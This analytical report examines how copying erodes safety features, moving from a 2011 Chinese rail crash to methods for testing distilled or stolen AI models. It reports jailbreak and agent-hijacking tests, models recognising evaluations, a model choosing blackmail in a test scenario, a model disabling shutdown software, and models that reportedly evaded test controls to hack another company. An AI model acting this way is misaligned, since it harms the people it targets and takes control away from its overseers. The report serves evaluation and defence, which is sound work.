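On 23 July 2011 a high-speed train ran into the back of another near Wenzhou in eastern China. The official inquiry counted 40 dead and 172 injured, according to Progressive Railroading's *Chinese rail crash caused by design flaws, relaxed safety controls* (2012). A joint venture with the Canadian company Bombardier had built one of the trains, and the other descended from a Japanese design that Kawasaki had licensed to China. People sometimes blame the crash on copied foreign trains.

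The inquiry found the fault in a trackside signalling unit called the LKD2-T1. Lightning struck the line, a fuse in the unit failed, and the unit stopped detecting the first train and left a signal green behind it, Railway Gazette reports. Railway engineers normally design signals to turn red when something breaks, for the same reason that a cut wire stops a Universal Robots arm. A Beijing institute belonging to China's state signalling company had designed the LKD2-T1, and Railway Gazette reported that the institute apologised five days after the crash.

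The inquiry also blamed a technician who noticed three faulty signals but missed the fourth, and it held 54 people responsible, including the former railway minister. The government was investigating its own railway, so it had reasons to protect senior officials but little reason to invent a defect in a state company's product.

These findings remove most of the support for the claim about copied trains. It is still fair to criticise China for hurriedly combining trains bought from abroad with signalling designed at home. The train licences couldn't have protected anyone from faults in signalling equipment that the licensors hadn't designed.

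### What drawings leave out

A licensee who receives every drawing may still lack tacit knowledge. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied this by interviewing scientists who were trying to build a TEA laser, a pulsed gas laser that operates at about atmospheric pressure. He found nobody who had succeeded using published papers alone. The successful builders had all been in contact with a laboratory that already had a working laser, and some scientists failed even with that contact.

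Small details caused much of the trouble. In one version of the laser, certain wires had to be very short. A circuit diagram shows which parts a wire connects but usually not how long it is, so a builder could follow the diagram exactly and end up with a laser that didn't work. The builder would notice that failure, but someone who copies a safety feature wrongly may not find out until an accident.

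MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, make a similar argument about nuclear weapons. Writing in The Independent, they recall that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff. A spy gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but its copy did not explode until 1949. Tacit knowledge explains only part of that delay, since the Soviet Union also had to produce the plutonium.

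MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that the knowledge could disappear if designers retired without training successors. Safety knowledge can be lost in the same way. A company that licenses a 30-year-old design may no longer employ anyone who remembers why a valve is where it is.

The reason for a safety margin is often one of the things missing. Suppose a drawing specifies a pipe wall 12 mm thick. The pressure requires 7 mm, the designers allowed 3 mm for corrosion over the plant's life, and they added 2 mm after an earlier pipe cracked. The drawing says only "12 mm". A licensee who calculates the strength of the pipe will get 7 mm, conclude that the original engineers were being cautious, and perhaps order 9 mm pipe to save steel. The new pipe will pass its pressure test and may not fail for 20 years. (These numbers are invented.)

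MacKenzie and Spinardi, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, point out that people could write down some tacit knowledge but perhaps not all of it. The owner could hand over the calculations behind the 12 mm figure and the report on the cracked pipe. An experienced operator's sense that a tank sounds wrong is much harder to put in a contract, so licensees send their staff to work at the original plant.

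Varadarajan complained of a similar gap at Bhopal, saying that the safety manuals recovered from the plant didn't mention the danger of water reacting with stored MIC. Workers who knew that the tank had to be kept cold, but not how water would react in a warm one, would have had less reason to worry when managers turned off the refrigeration.

### Conditions that helped

Three conditions seem to have helped safety features survive: continuing contact with the original designers, a regulator with the independence and staff to act, and local engineers who could redesign the system. The combination varied from case to case.

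| | Bhopal | APR1400 | Indian reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with the original designers | Faded after 1982 | Continued for decades under licence | Ended by 1976; limited exchange later |
| Regulator | Too few inspectors | Several national regulators | Not independent of the operator's owner |
| Local ability to redesign | Yes, for the detailed design | Strong | Strong |
| Result | Protections lost in operation | Mostly kept or replaced; one wall dropped | Protections added, but a known turbine fault left alone |

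Three cases can't show how much each condition mattered, especially since reactors get far more scrutiny than pesticide plants in any country. But the cases are evidence against relying on any single condition. Local engineers were skilled enough to do most of the detailed design at Bhopal, but the refrigeration was still turned off. Contact with Union Carbide wasn't enough either, since its experts found the missing slip blinds two years before the disaster.

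Bhopal and Narora most clearly lacked effective regulation. In both places somebody had identified a dangerous practice or part and recommended a change, but nobody with authority over the operator made sure it happened. By contrast, the Emirates' regulator has carried out more than 335 inspections of the Barakah plant and its suppliers, according to ENEC's *Safety and the APR 1400*. But ENEC owns the plant and is advertising its safety, and the count doesn't measure how thorough the inspections were.

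The ability to redesign matters most when a copy is built somewhere with different hazards or rules. Korean engineers could add a second wall for Europe because they understood the reactor well enough to change it. A copier who can only reproduce the drawings depends on the original designers having planned for the new site's conditions.

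## Test the copy against the original

The cables for South Korea's first two APR1400 reactors met the specification on paper but failed when engineers retested them. A copied AI model can also come with reassuring documents, so an assessor has to test it. Testing the copy alone shows whether it is safe enough to use, but finding out whether copying made it less safe usually requires testing two other systems as well.

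### The procedure

The assessor begins by listing the original's safety features in each of the four locations and writing down what should happen if each one works. For a chat service, the list might include a model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, a filter that blocks requests for malware, and staff who close abusive accounts within a day. The assessor could test the model and the filter by sending harmful requests, and test the staff by reporting an abusive account and timing the response.

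The test compares the original, the copy and the *starting model*, which is the model the copier had before training it on the original's outputs. Without the starting model, nobody can tell whether a copy that refuses less than the original lost its refusals during copying or never had them. If the copier took the original's weights, the original is also the starting model, so two systems are enough.

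The assessor should test each system as its users get it and, where possible, again without the host's filters. Testing without the filters shows whether the copied model itself got worse or, like the stolen chat model in the earlier example, only lost its filter. Outsiders usually can't switch off a closed service's filters, though developers sometimes give government testers a version without them.

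All the systems should get the same requests in the same languages, with the same settings and the same judge. Some requests should include a *jailbreak*, wording designed to make a model answer something it would normally refuse. Different jailbreaks work on different models, so testing with only one could make a model that resists it look safer than it is. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model and used the most effective.

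Choosing the best of 30 attacks by testing them on a small set of requests can exaggerate how well it works, because its success on those requests is partly luck. CAISI avoids this problem in its tests of attacks on AI agents by using one set of scenarios to choose the best attack and another to measure its success.

The assessor should also send harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on harmful requests but be useless.

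Assessors should also test ordinary ability, because an incompetent model can look safe. When Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B in Swahili before distillation, 87% of its replies were incoherent or irrelevant, so at most 13% could have been unsafe, even if the model never refused a request. An assessor should count incoherent and irrelevant replies separately and also report unsafe replies as a share of the rest.

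Judges also make mistakes. Zhang's team compared GPT-4o's verdicts with people's on 300 replies. GPT-4o labeled 150 of them unsafe, while the people labeled 136 unsafe. That difference of nearly 5 percentage points is larger than the 2.6-point rise the team measured in Qwen. Using the same judge before and after distillation should cancel much of the error, unless distillation changes the style of the answers in a way that affects the judge's verdicts.

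### Calculating retention

The assessor can now put a number on retention:

Retention = (starting rate − copy's rate) ÷ (starting rate − original's rate)

All three are unsafe-answer rates. The numerator is how much safer the copy is than the starting model, and the denominator is how much safer the original is. A copy scores 1 if it is as safe as the original, 0 if it is only as safe as the starting model, and below 0 if it is less safe than that.

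Qwen3-8B gave unsafe answers 5.7% of the time before training on replies from OpenAI's o1-mini and 8.3% of the time afterward. o1-mini itself gave unsafe answers 3.1% of the time.

(5.7 − 8.3) ÷ (5.7 − 3.1) = −2.6 ÷ 2.6 = −1

Qwen moved away from its teacher by as much as the original gap between them. This result held over several training runs, with an average rate of 8.62% and a retention of −1.1. Training on simple refusals alone lowered the rate to 4.03% and raised retention to 0.64.

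| Student | Retention after training on all replies | Retention after training on simple refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | −0.15 | 0.70 |
| Gemma-2-2B | −8.7 | −3.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | −1.0 | 0.64 |

Gemma's retention of −8.7 is so low partly because Gemma began only 1.9 points behind o1-mini, and dividing by such a small gap exaggerates any change. In the Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese tests, Qwen started at 2.7%, almost level with o1-mini's 2.6%, and rose to 4.4%. Its retention there is −17, although the rise was only 1.7 points. Assessors should therefore publish the three rates next to the retention figure, and leave retention out if the original and the starting model are about equally safe.

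For copied weights, the original and the starting model are the same, so the fraction's denominator is zero. The assessor can instead report how much the unsafe-answer rate changed.

The formula also fails when the original is less safe than the starting model, as in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*. On the 50 harmful medical requests, the starting model gave unsafe answers 46% of the time, compared with 66% for the original, Meditron, and 86% for the copy.

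(46 − 86) ÷ (46 − 66) = −40 ÷ −20 = 2

A student's unsafe answers nearly doubled, but because the two minus signs cancel, the result taken literally means that the student kept twice its teacher's safety.

The result depends on the choice of measure here too. The same study recorded how often each model gave a substantive reply instead of refusing. The starting model did so 78% of the time, Meditron 14% and the student 94%. By that measure Meditron is much safer than the starting model, so the formula can be applied, and it gives a retention of −0.25. An assessor should choose the measure before seeing the results, since otherwise it's easy to pick the one that gives the preferred answer.

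### Allowing for chance

Fifty requests are few enough for luck to matter. The medical student gave 43 unsafe answers and Meditron gave 33, so the gap is 20 percentage points. Treating the two sets of answers as independent samples, the standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary between samples, is

√(0.86 × 0.14 ÷ 50 + 0.66 × 0.34 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.083

A rough 95% interval for the safety gap, 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from 4 to 36 points. The student was probably less safe than Meditron, but the true gap could be small or large.

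However, both models got the same 50 requests, so the samples weren't independent. The verdicts on their answers differed for only 10 requests, and since the student had 10 more unsafe answers, the student's answer must have been the unsafe one each time. If the two models were equally safe, the chance of all 10 differences going the same way would be about 0.2%. An interval that accounts for the pairing runs from roughly 9 to 31 points. Using the same requests for every system therefore gives a more precise answer without extra testing, provided the assessor keeps the result for each request.

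A large test can give less information than its size suggests if many of its requests are similar. The study's 5,000-request test put the student 16.4 points above Meditron, with a margin of error of about 2 points by the usual formula. But another model wrote those requests by rewording each request in a much smaller set about 100 times. If a model answers one request about forging a prescription, it will probably answer most of the rewordings, so the real uncertainty is larger.

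Small differences need a lot of requests. In a 50-request test, Qwen's rise of 2.6 points would amount to about one extra unsafe answer.

### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM

In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. When a common jailbreak was used, R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8%.

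CAISI also tested *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow the attacker's instructions than agents running on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran downloaded weights instead of using DeepSeek's own service, so the test didn't include any filters on DeepSeek's servers. That is the right test for a company that plans to host the model itself, but it may make DeepSeek's app look less safe than it is. One of the American models, gpt-oss, also has open weights, so comparing R1-0528 with gpt-oss alone would be fairer than comparing it with all four American models.

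CAISI's next two evaluations of Chinese models are useful for planning tests of refusals and jailbreaks, though they didn't report any. In December 2025, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. An assessor looking for replaced safeguards only in English would have missed most of this agreement.

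In DeepSeek's own tests, its V4 Pro model performed about as well as American models released two months earlier. But CAISI (2026) used some unpublished tests and found V4 Pro closer to GPT-5, then about eight months old. A developer can choose flattering tests, and a model may have seen public test questions during training. Both problems could affect safety tests too, so an assessor should keep some of the harmful requests private.

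CAISI's July 2026 report on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI, is the most useful of these evaluations because it tested several kinds of safety behaviour, with mixed results.

| Test | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|
| 30 malicious cyber requests | Refused most, even with a jailbreak |
| 10 exploit-development tasks | Never refused |
| Sensitive biology questions | Answered more than American models but fewer than other Chinese models |
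| 31 public hijacking attacks | None succeeded |
| Automated search for new hijacking attacks | Held out longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as American ones |

An *exploit* is a program that takes advantage of a security flaw. The 30 cyber requests had a clearly malicious purpose, while the exploit tasks didn't, which probably explains why GLM-5.2 refused the requests but not the tasks. A tester who used only chat questions would have concluded that its cyber safeguards were good. Ten tasks are also a small sample, since a model that refused a quarter of such tasks would have about a 6% chance of refusing none of the ten.

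The biology comparison is harder to interpret because CAISI ran the American models with their outside filters on, as the public gets them, and GLM-5.2 without any, as someone who downloads the weights would get it. The American models' lower rate could come from the filters, the models' own refusals or both. CAISI measured ability using versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without the filters. Giving those versions the same biology questions would show how much difference the filters made.

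### Kimi K3

The British government's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, Moonshot's next flagship. They found that its safeguards didn't stop it from trying to write exploits or carry out attacks (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

Most of the assessment concerns skill. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Nobody defended the simulated network, so K3 would probably do worse against a real company with a security team.

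The testers had switched off the American models' outside filters to measure what those models could do. The figures therefore show that K3 is less skilled, but not whether it helps attackers more readily than the public versions of those models. Safety depends on skill as well as willingness, because a copy that never refuses is less dangerous if it can't finish an attack.

Even the skill scores depend on the set-up. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a score of 24.4% for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, the exploit-writing test in the joint assessment. CAISI's own report on GLM-5.2, earlier in July, gave 21.4%. The three-point difference hardly matters when the leading American models score 76.2%, but it would matter in a close comparison. Assessors should test the original and the copy together rather than reuse the original's score from an older report.

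### A comparison that changed too much at once

*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), an independent report from Anzen Research, tested K3 in two ways. One set of tests used Moonshot's own service, with its filter active and the model reasoning before it answered. The other ran the official weights on another company's servers, with no outside filter and reasoning turned off.

| Measure | Moonshot's service, with reasoning and filter | Weights on another host, with neither |
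|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | 70% | 4% |
| Unsafe requests refused | 98% | 86.5% |
| Blackmail in an invented scenario | 4% | 22–26% |
| Honesty score, from 0 to 1 | 0.94 | 0.51 |

Each blackmail rate comes from 100 runs, so the difference is probably not due to chance. But the filter, the reasoning setting and the host all changed at the same time. K3 might blackmail people less when it reasons first, or Moonshot's filter might have blocked some of the blackmail.

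One more run, with the weights on the other host still unfiltered but reasoning turned on, would separate the main explanations. If blackmail fell to about 4%, reasoning would be the likely cause. If it stayed near 25%, the filter would become the leading candidate.

The cause is clearer for the harmless requests. Agarwal found that Moonshot's service returned empty answers to most of them, which suggests that the filter blocked them, because a model normally writes something when it refuses. Run from its weights alone, K3 refused few harmless requests and most unsafe ones, but someone who tested only the service might have thought it far too cautious.

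K3 also didn't look unusually weak on a standard set of jailbreaks. It scored 0.048, close to the 0.053 of OpenAI's older GPT-4o (lower is safer). Agarwal did this small audit alone, and he warns against relying on any single figure from it.

### Models that recognise a test

Models increasingly detect when they are being tested, and they may behave better as a result. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost never detecting tests to nearly matching American ones within a few months. The research came from the lab Neo Research, and Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models.

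Agarwal read 100 records of K3's reasoning and judged that K3 had recognised the test in every one. In 42 it quoted the test's name, and in 53 it mentioned Anthropic, whose published research describes the blackmail scenario. These references don't establish that K3 learned from Claude, because it could just as easily have learned about the research from the web.

Recognising a test doesn't guarantee good behaviour. With reasoning turned off, K3 recognised 91% of the blackmail tests and still chose blackmail in about a quarter of them. But recognition can distort a comparison if the copy recognises tests more often than the original. Assessors can reduce this distortion by disguising harmful requests as ordinary work and by recording how often each system mentions a test.

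### DeepSeek's October model

In October 2026, Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, ran 34 evaluations on DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash-1017, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. The model was safer than earlier V4 models in several, including those involving blackmail and dangerous tools.

In one test, software was about to shut the model down. The model disabled that software in 39% of runs when it received only a warning, and in 2% when it was explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. An assessor who used only the first wording would have formed a very different impression of the model from one who used only the second.

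Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* reports that the model approached or matched leading closed models in several areas. Fangcun says it received no funding from DeepSeek and warns that the model often seemed to recognise the tests.

Fangcun used DeepSeek's public service, while CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own computers, so the difference between their figures is not a reliable measure of DeepSeek's progress. Fangcun also tested between 4 and 25 October, but DeepSeek released this version on 17 October. The earlier tests may have covered the older models, or DeepSeek may have offered the new version before its official release. Assessors can avoid this uncertainty by recording the exact version tested for each result.

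### Weak safeguards aren't proof of copying

The Just Security commentary *Test Standardize Restrict Chinese AI* describes Chinese models' safeguards as "consistently weak" and in the next sentence accuses their developers of distilling American models. None of these evaluations shows that copying contributed to the weakness, although readers of the commentary could easily conclude that it was the cause. Copying may have contributed, given how easily distillation eroded refusals in small models.

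None of these comparisons includes all three systems needed to calculate a retention figure: the teacher, the copy, and the copy's model before distillation. CAISI compared DeepSeek's models with American models in general, not with a known teacher. It also didn't have DeepSeek's models from before the alleged distillation, so it couldn't measure the starting rate.

Nobody outside the companies knows how much distilled data went into each model either. Anthropic's count of Zhipu's exchanges covers 17 days of June and July 2026, and Zhipu, now called Z.AI, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. If those days were consecutive, they began on 15 June at the earliest, so almost none of that traffic could have helped train GLM-5.2. The US agencies allege that Chinese companies began distilling much earlier, but they don't give an amount for GLM-5.2.

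Each developer also makes its own decisions about safety training. Suppose a company's model gives unsafe answers to 30% of harmful requests before distillation, 45% afterward, and 10% once the company has added its own safety training. The original's rate is 2%. Copying added 15 points and the company's training removed 35, but an outsider who sees only the 10% and the 2% might blame copying for the 8-point gap. Another company could reach the same 10% without copying anything, by doing less safety training.

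V4.1 Flash-1017 is one of the two models that, according to The Information's unnamed sources, relied heavily on outputs from GPT-6 Astra. If those sources are right, a model that learned a great deal from a rival's outputs was still safer than its predecessors in several of the Fangcun tests. DeepSeek may have improved its safety training, or the copied answers may have helped, but an outsider can't tell which from the final rates.

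The developers could settle much of this by testing their models before and after distillation, but they rarely publish any safety results. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released by mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 (3.6%), and only nine had results by launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The companies may have run tests privately. SemiAnalysis didn't give a comparable figure for American developers, so its count can't be used to compare the two groups.

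A buyer can act on the test results without knowing what caused them. If a model answers 94% of malicious requests that use a common jailbreak, a bank shouldn't offer it to customers without further protection, whether or not the developer copied anything. The cause matters more to a developer trying to fix the model and to a government deciding whether to punish the copying.

### Testing a copied robot

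People assessing robots can follow much the same procedure, using instruments instead of prompts. They compare the copy with the original and, if the copier already made robots, with the copier's earlier model.

| Check | What the tester does | Sign of a lost safety feature |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Triggers a stop and measures the time and distance | The copy takes longer or travels further |
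| Contact force | Drives the arm into a force sensor | The copy pushes harder |
| Fault injection | Disconnects a wire, a sensor or a safety channel | The copy keeps moving, or restarts before anyone repairs it |
| Certificate | Asks the issuing body which model and software it covers | The certificate is fake or covers another machine |
| Update record | Compares the copy's software history with the original's safety fixes | A fix is missing |

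The stopping test should run both arms at the same speed, with the heaviest permitted load and at full reach. A copy that can manage only half the original's speed will stop sooner even if its brakes are no better. For the same reason, a chatbot test should measure ability as well as refusals.

Testers should look at the slowest stop as well as the average, because a single slow stop can injure a worker. Repeating the test gives only limited assurance. If an arm stops properly 59 times in a row, a tester can be about 95% confident that it fails less than one time in 20, which would still be a terrible failure rate for an emergency stop.

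*Fault injection* means breaking something on purpose to see how the machine responds. In an afternoon, it can reveal a missing protection that might not matter for years of normal use. For example, Universal Robots' arms check their brakes before cutting power. To find out whether a copy does the same, a tester could support the arm from below, prevent a brake from engaging, and order a shutdown. If the copy lacks the check, it will cut the power and the arm will sink onto the support.

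Testers should also count unnecessary stops. A robot arm that halts every few minutes for no reason may be safe in the laboratory, but workers who are behind schedule might disable whatever keeps stopping it.

A tester can check the certificate with one email to the issuing body. They should not rely on the label, because counterfeiters can fake a certification mark, as they did on the phone adapters. The update record needs a closer look, because a robot can be an excellent copy when it leaves the factory and then miss every later fix.

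If the robot runs on an AI model, the assessor should also give it dangerous orders while it controls a real or simulated arm, with nobody within reach. Asking the model about those orders in a chat window isn't enough. Sun and colleagues found that chat models refuse far less often when they control a robot.

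## Choose how to keep safety features in copies

Once an assessor knows which safety features a copy has lost, somebody has to restore them or prevent the same loss in the next copy. The original's developer can try to stop the copying, build safeguards that survive it, or share the safeguards for free. Governments can require all products, including copies, to be safe.

| Remedy | Routes it addresses | Best evidence that it works | Who must act | Main cost |
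|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent the copy | Training on outputs; theft of weights, code or documents | Copiers extract 90–99% less of Claude's reasoning, by Anthropic's own count | Developers; governments for sanctions | Restrictions on honest customers |
| Build in safeguards that survive | Obtaining weights; to some extent, training on outputs | Small models resisted 10,000 steps of training on the subject their developers had left out | The developer, before release | Lost knowledge and extra training |
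| Make safety easy to copy | Any route, if the copier is willing | Ten examples restored a damaged model's refusals | Developers and copiers | Giving up an exclusive feature |
| Require safety of every product | Any route, if somebody sells the copy | Generic medicines; little evidence yet for AI | Governments | Testing and inspection |

### Protecting a model's reasoning

AI companies concentrate on protecting their models' hidden reasoning, which rivals value more than the final answers. On 12 October 2026 Anthropic said new safeguards had cut the data harvested from Claude by 90% to 99%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. It also said copiers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. Both figures almost certainly describe the same result, since a tenfold drop is 90% and a hundredfold drop is 99%. They don't cover Claude's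 ordinary answers, which a copier can still save and train on.

The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes three defences. Anthropic restricts the movement of reasoning between accounts, runs a two-stage classifier to detect attempts to extract it, and bans or limits persistent offenders. IBTimes UK reports that the bans often come within two hours of a campaign's start.

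The defence also affects honest customers. Anthropic says the classifier wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, but a business that sends 50,000 requests a day could still lose dozens of them. Since 24 September Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests even when Claude gives no answer, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*, so a customer can pay for a request that was blocked by mistake. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* warns that developers whose software rewrites earlier parts of a conversation may have to change it. Anthropic has lost revenue too, since it says it turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic.

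OpenAI tested its defences with automated attacks. It reports that attacks on reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time, on average, against GPT-6 Astra at launch and 0.2% of the time against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The success rate of attacks on reasoning from the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to Asianet Newsable. An attacker would use whichever method worked better, so the fairest summary is a drop from 54% to 0.9%, or about sixtyfold.

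Even at a 0.9% success rate, a million attempts would succeed 9,000 times if nobody stopped them, so closing accounts quickly matters as much as the test score. OpenAI says it acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

Both companies measured their own defences, and their figures aren't comparable because Anthropic counted what copiers extracted from its live service, while OpenAI ran an internal test. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that Anthropic's count doesn't show whether copiers gave up or went to another provider. IBTimes UK's sources say that Anthropic's restrictions pushed Chinese labs towards OpenAI. If so, some of the copying that Anthropic stopped moved to OpenAI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now share information about these campaigns, which should make it harder for copiers to move between companies. Anthropic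 admits that it doesn't know how long its defences will hold.

None of these defences makes a copy safer. They may leave the copier with a less capable model, which could do less damage. But the copier can still train on ordinary answers, which were enough to erode refusals in the experiments on small models.

### Keeping the weights from thieves

Someone who steals a model's weights can copy it without querying it. In 2025 OpenAI reportedly moved some of its technology onto offline systems, blocked outside network connections unless staff approved them, and installed fingerprint scanners, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI is reportedly upping security following rumored foreign threats*.

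Developers can also limit how fast data leaves the computers that hold the weights. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte and the limit is one megabyte per second. Copying them out would take more than 11 days, which gives the security team time to notice. The limit also slows researchers who have good reasons to move large files.

Developers have to secure model weights against the models they are testing, as well as against outsiders and disloyal employees. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, recalls that OpenAI's models got around the controls on a test in July 2026 and hacked another company, Hugging Face. A model that can do this might also be able to copy weights.

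Nobody publishes a success rate for weight security, and companies have reasons not to disclose thefts. Weight security also can't protect a model whose developer has already released the weights.

### Sanctions and chip controls

American law doesn't explicitly prohibit distillation, Hansen notes in arguing for the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. According to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*, the bill would direct the government to identify Chinese and Russian organisations that improperly extract results from American models, and to consider sanctioning them. One possible penalty is being added to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts access to American technology. Congress had not passed the bill when Hansen wrote in mid-November 2026.

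The government can use the list without the bill. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said listings and financial sanctions were "on the table" for companies that covertly distil American models on an industrial scale, according to The Indian Express' *China accuses US of ‘AI hegemonism’, threatens countermeasures over potential probes*.

Restrictions on computing power have moved faster. On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres abroad (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment to the annual defence package, which still had to pass (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*).

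These measures could slow copiers considerably. The Business Times reports that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. But The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the government and American AI companies clamping down at the same time, so it would be unclear which of them caused a late release.

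A shortage of computing power could also make the copies less safe. Chinese developers need chips for safety training as well as for teaching a model to write code, and a company in a hurry might cut the safety training first. Nobody has shown that this is happening, but a government that imposes chip controls for safety reasons should check whether it is.

In *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic*, Semafor's technology editor objects that governments can't stop software at the border and should harden their own defences instead. The objection is strong for Kimi K3 because Moonshot released the model's weights. Sanctions might delay Moonshot's next model, but they can't recall the copies of K3 that people have already downloaded.

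### Whose interests the safety argument serves

The companies that warn about unsafe copies would also benefit if those copies disappeared. OpenRouter is a service that gives developers access to hundreds of AI models. Chinese models have made up at least 30% of business use there every week since February, according to Singh in *Why Moonshot AI's launch has put Chinese startups in US crosshairs*. Many of these models cost much less than American ones. China's commerce ministry calls the American threats "AI hegemonism".

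The warnings could be true even if the motive behind them is commercial. Researchers with no chatbot to protect ran experiments on small models and found that distillation often weakens refusals. But if safety were the accusers' main concern, they would publish refusal tests of the copies, and they would object less to a distilled model that passed the same tests as the original. So far they have mostly published counts of accounts and exchanges.

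A general ban on distillation would do a lot of harm. Anthropic acknowledges that leading labs routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and CNAS notes that OpenAI offers tools that let business customers train their own models this way. A rule aimed at unsafe copies would have to allow these uses, so it would probably work better if it required tests of the finished model instead of investigations into how the developer trained it.

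### Safeguards built into the weights

A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data. If a model has never learned how to make a pathogen more infectious, removing its refusals won't reveal the method. A student model trained on its answers can't learn the method from them either, although the copier's starting model may already contain it.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) tested models with 6.9 billion weights, trained from scratch on data with text related to biological threats filtered out. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens about the subject. The filtered models resisted this much better than models given safeguards after pre-training, which typically failed within a few dozen steps. The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities in the filtered models.

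The filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt. Someone who copies such a model and connects it to a search engine may therefore undo much of the protection without changing the weights. Filtering also removes facts that a vaccine researcher might need.

Filtering training data would probably work less well for cyberattacks than for biology. Someone building a biological weapon needs particular facts, but a model can learn to find security flaws from ordinary programming data, so filtering out everything useful to a hacker would leave a model that couldn't program.

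Developers can also train a model so that later training doesn't easily remove its safeguards. Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) developed a method called TAR, which repeatedly simulates an attempt to remove a safeguard and adjusts the weights to make the attempt fail. But Qi and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, found that small changes to the retraining could defeat protections of this kind, even though the models resisted the attacks their developers had tried.

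More of the usual safety training doesn't solve the problem. Guo and colleagues gave some models extra safety training, but those models still lost most of their refusals after 100 harmless examples.

Distillation itself may help remove unwanted skills. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee and colleagues (2025) first trained a model to suppress an unwanted skill. Such training normally leaves the skill in the weights, where it is easy to recover. They then partly scrambled a copy's weights and trained the copy on the first model's outputs. The copy reproduced the wanted behaviour without recovering much of the unwanted skill. In small experiments with language and arithmetic, this worked as well as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data and took 60% to 80% of the computing power.

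Here the developer wants the copy to lose a skill. Distillation can drop a skill that never appears in the teacher's answers, just as it can drop a refusal that nobody triggers. But the method is expensive, and a company that spent $100 million training a model would probably be reluctant to spend another $60 million. Nobody has shown that the method works on a frontier model, either.

### Giving the safeguards away

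Some copiers lose a safety feature by accident and would like it back. The best evidence that developers can help them comes from Guo's experiments, in which ten safety examples were enough to repair a lightly retrained model. A developer could publish a few hundred such examples with every open-weight model, and a hospital that retrained the model on its paperwork could add them with little extra work. The hospital would still have to test the result, because examples of refusals didn't help every student model in Zhang's experiments.

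Developers have started to publish other parts of their safety work. OpenAI put its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, in the public domain in 2025, and Anthropic did the same with Claude's constitution in January 2026. OpenAI has also released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that check text against a policy the user writes. Someone who copies a system but doesn't receive its filter could use one of these models instead.

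Nobody seems to have measured how much safer these documents and tools have made other companies' models. A specification only describes the behaviour, so the copier still has to pay for the training that produces it. The published rules may also help people find requests just inside the permitted limits. A copier who wants a model that never refuses can ignore the documents and tools entirely.

Volvo's seat belt is the usual example of a company giving away a safety feature. Nils Bohlin, a Volvo engineer, designed the three-point belt, which crosses the lap and chest. Volvo introduced it in 1959 and let other carmakers use the patent for free. American regulators estimate that belts cut the risk of death by about 45% for people in the front seats of cars.

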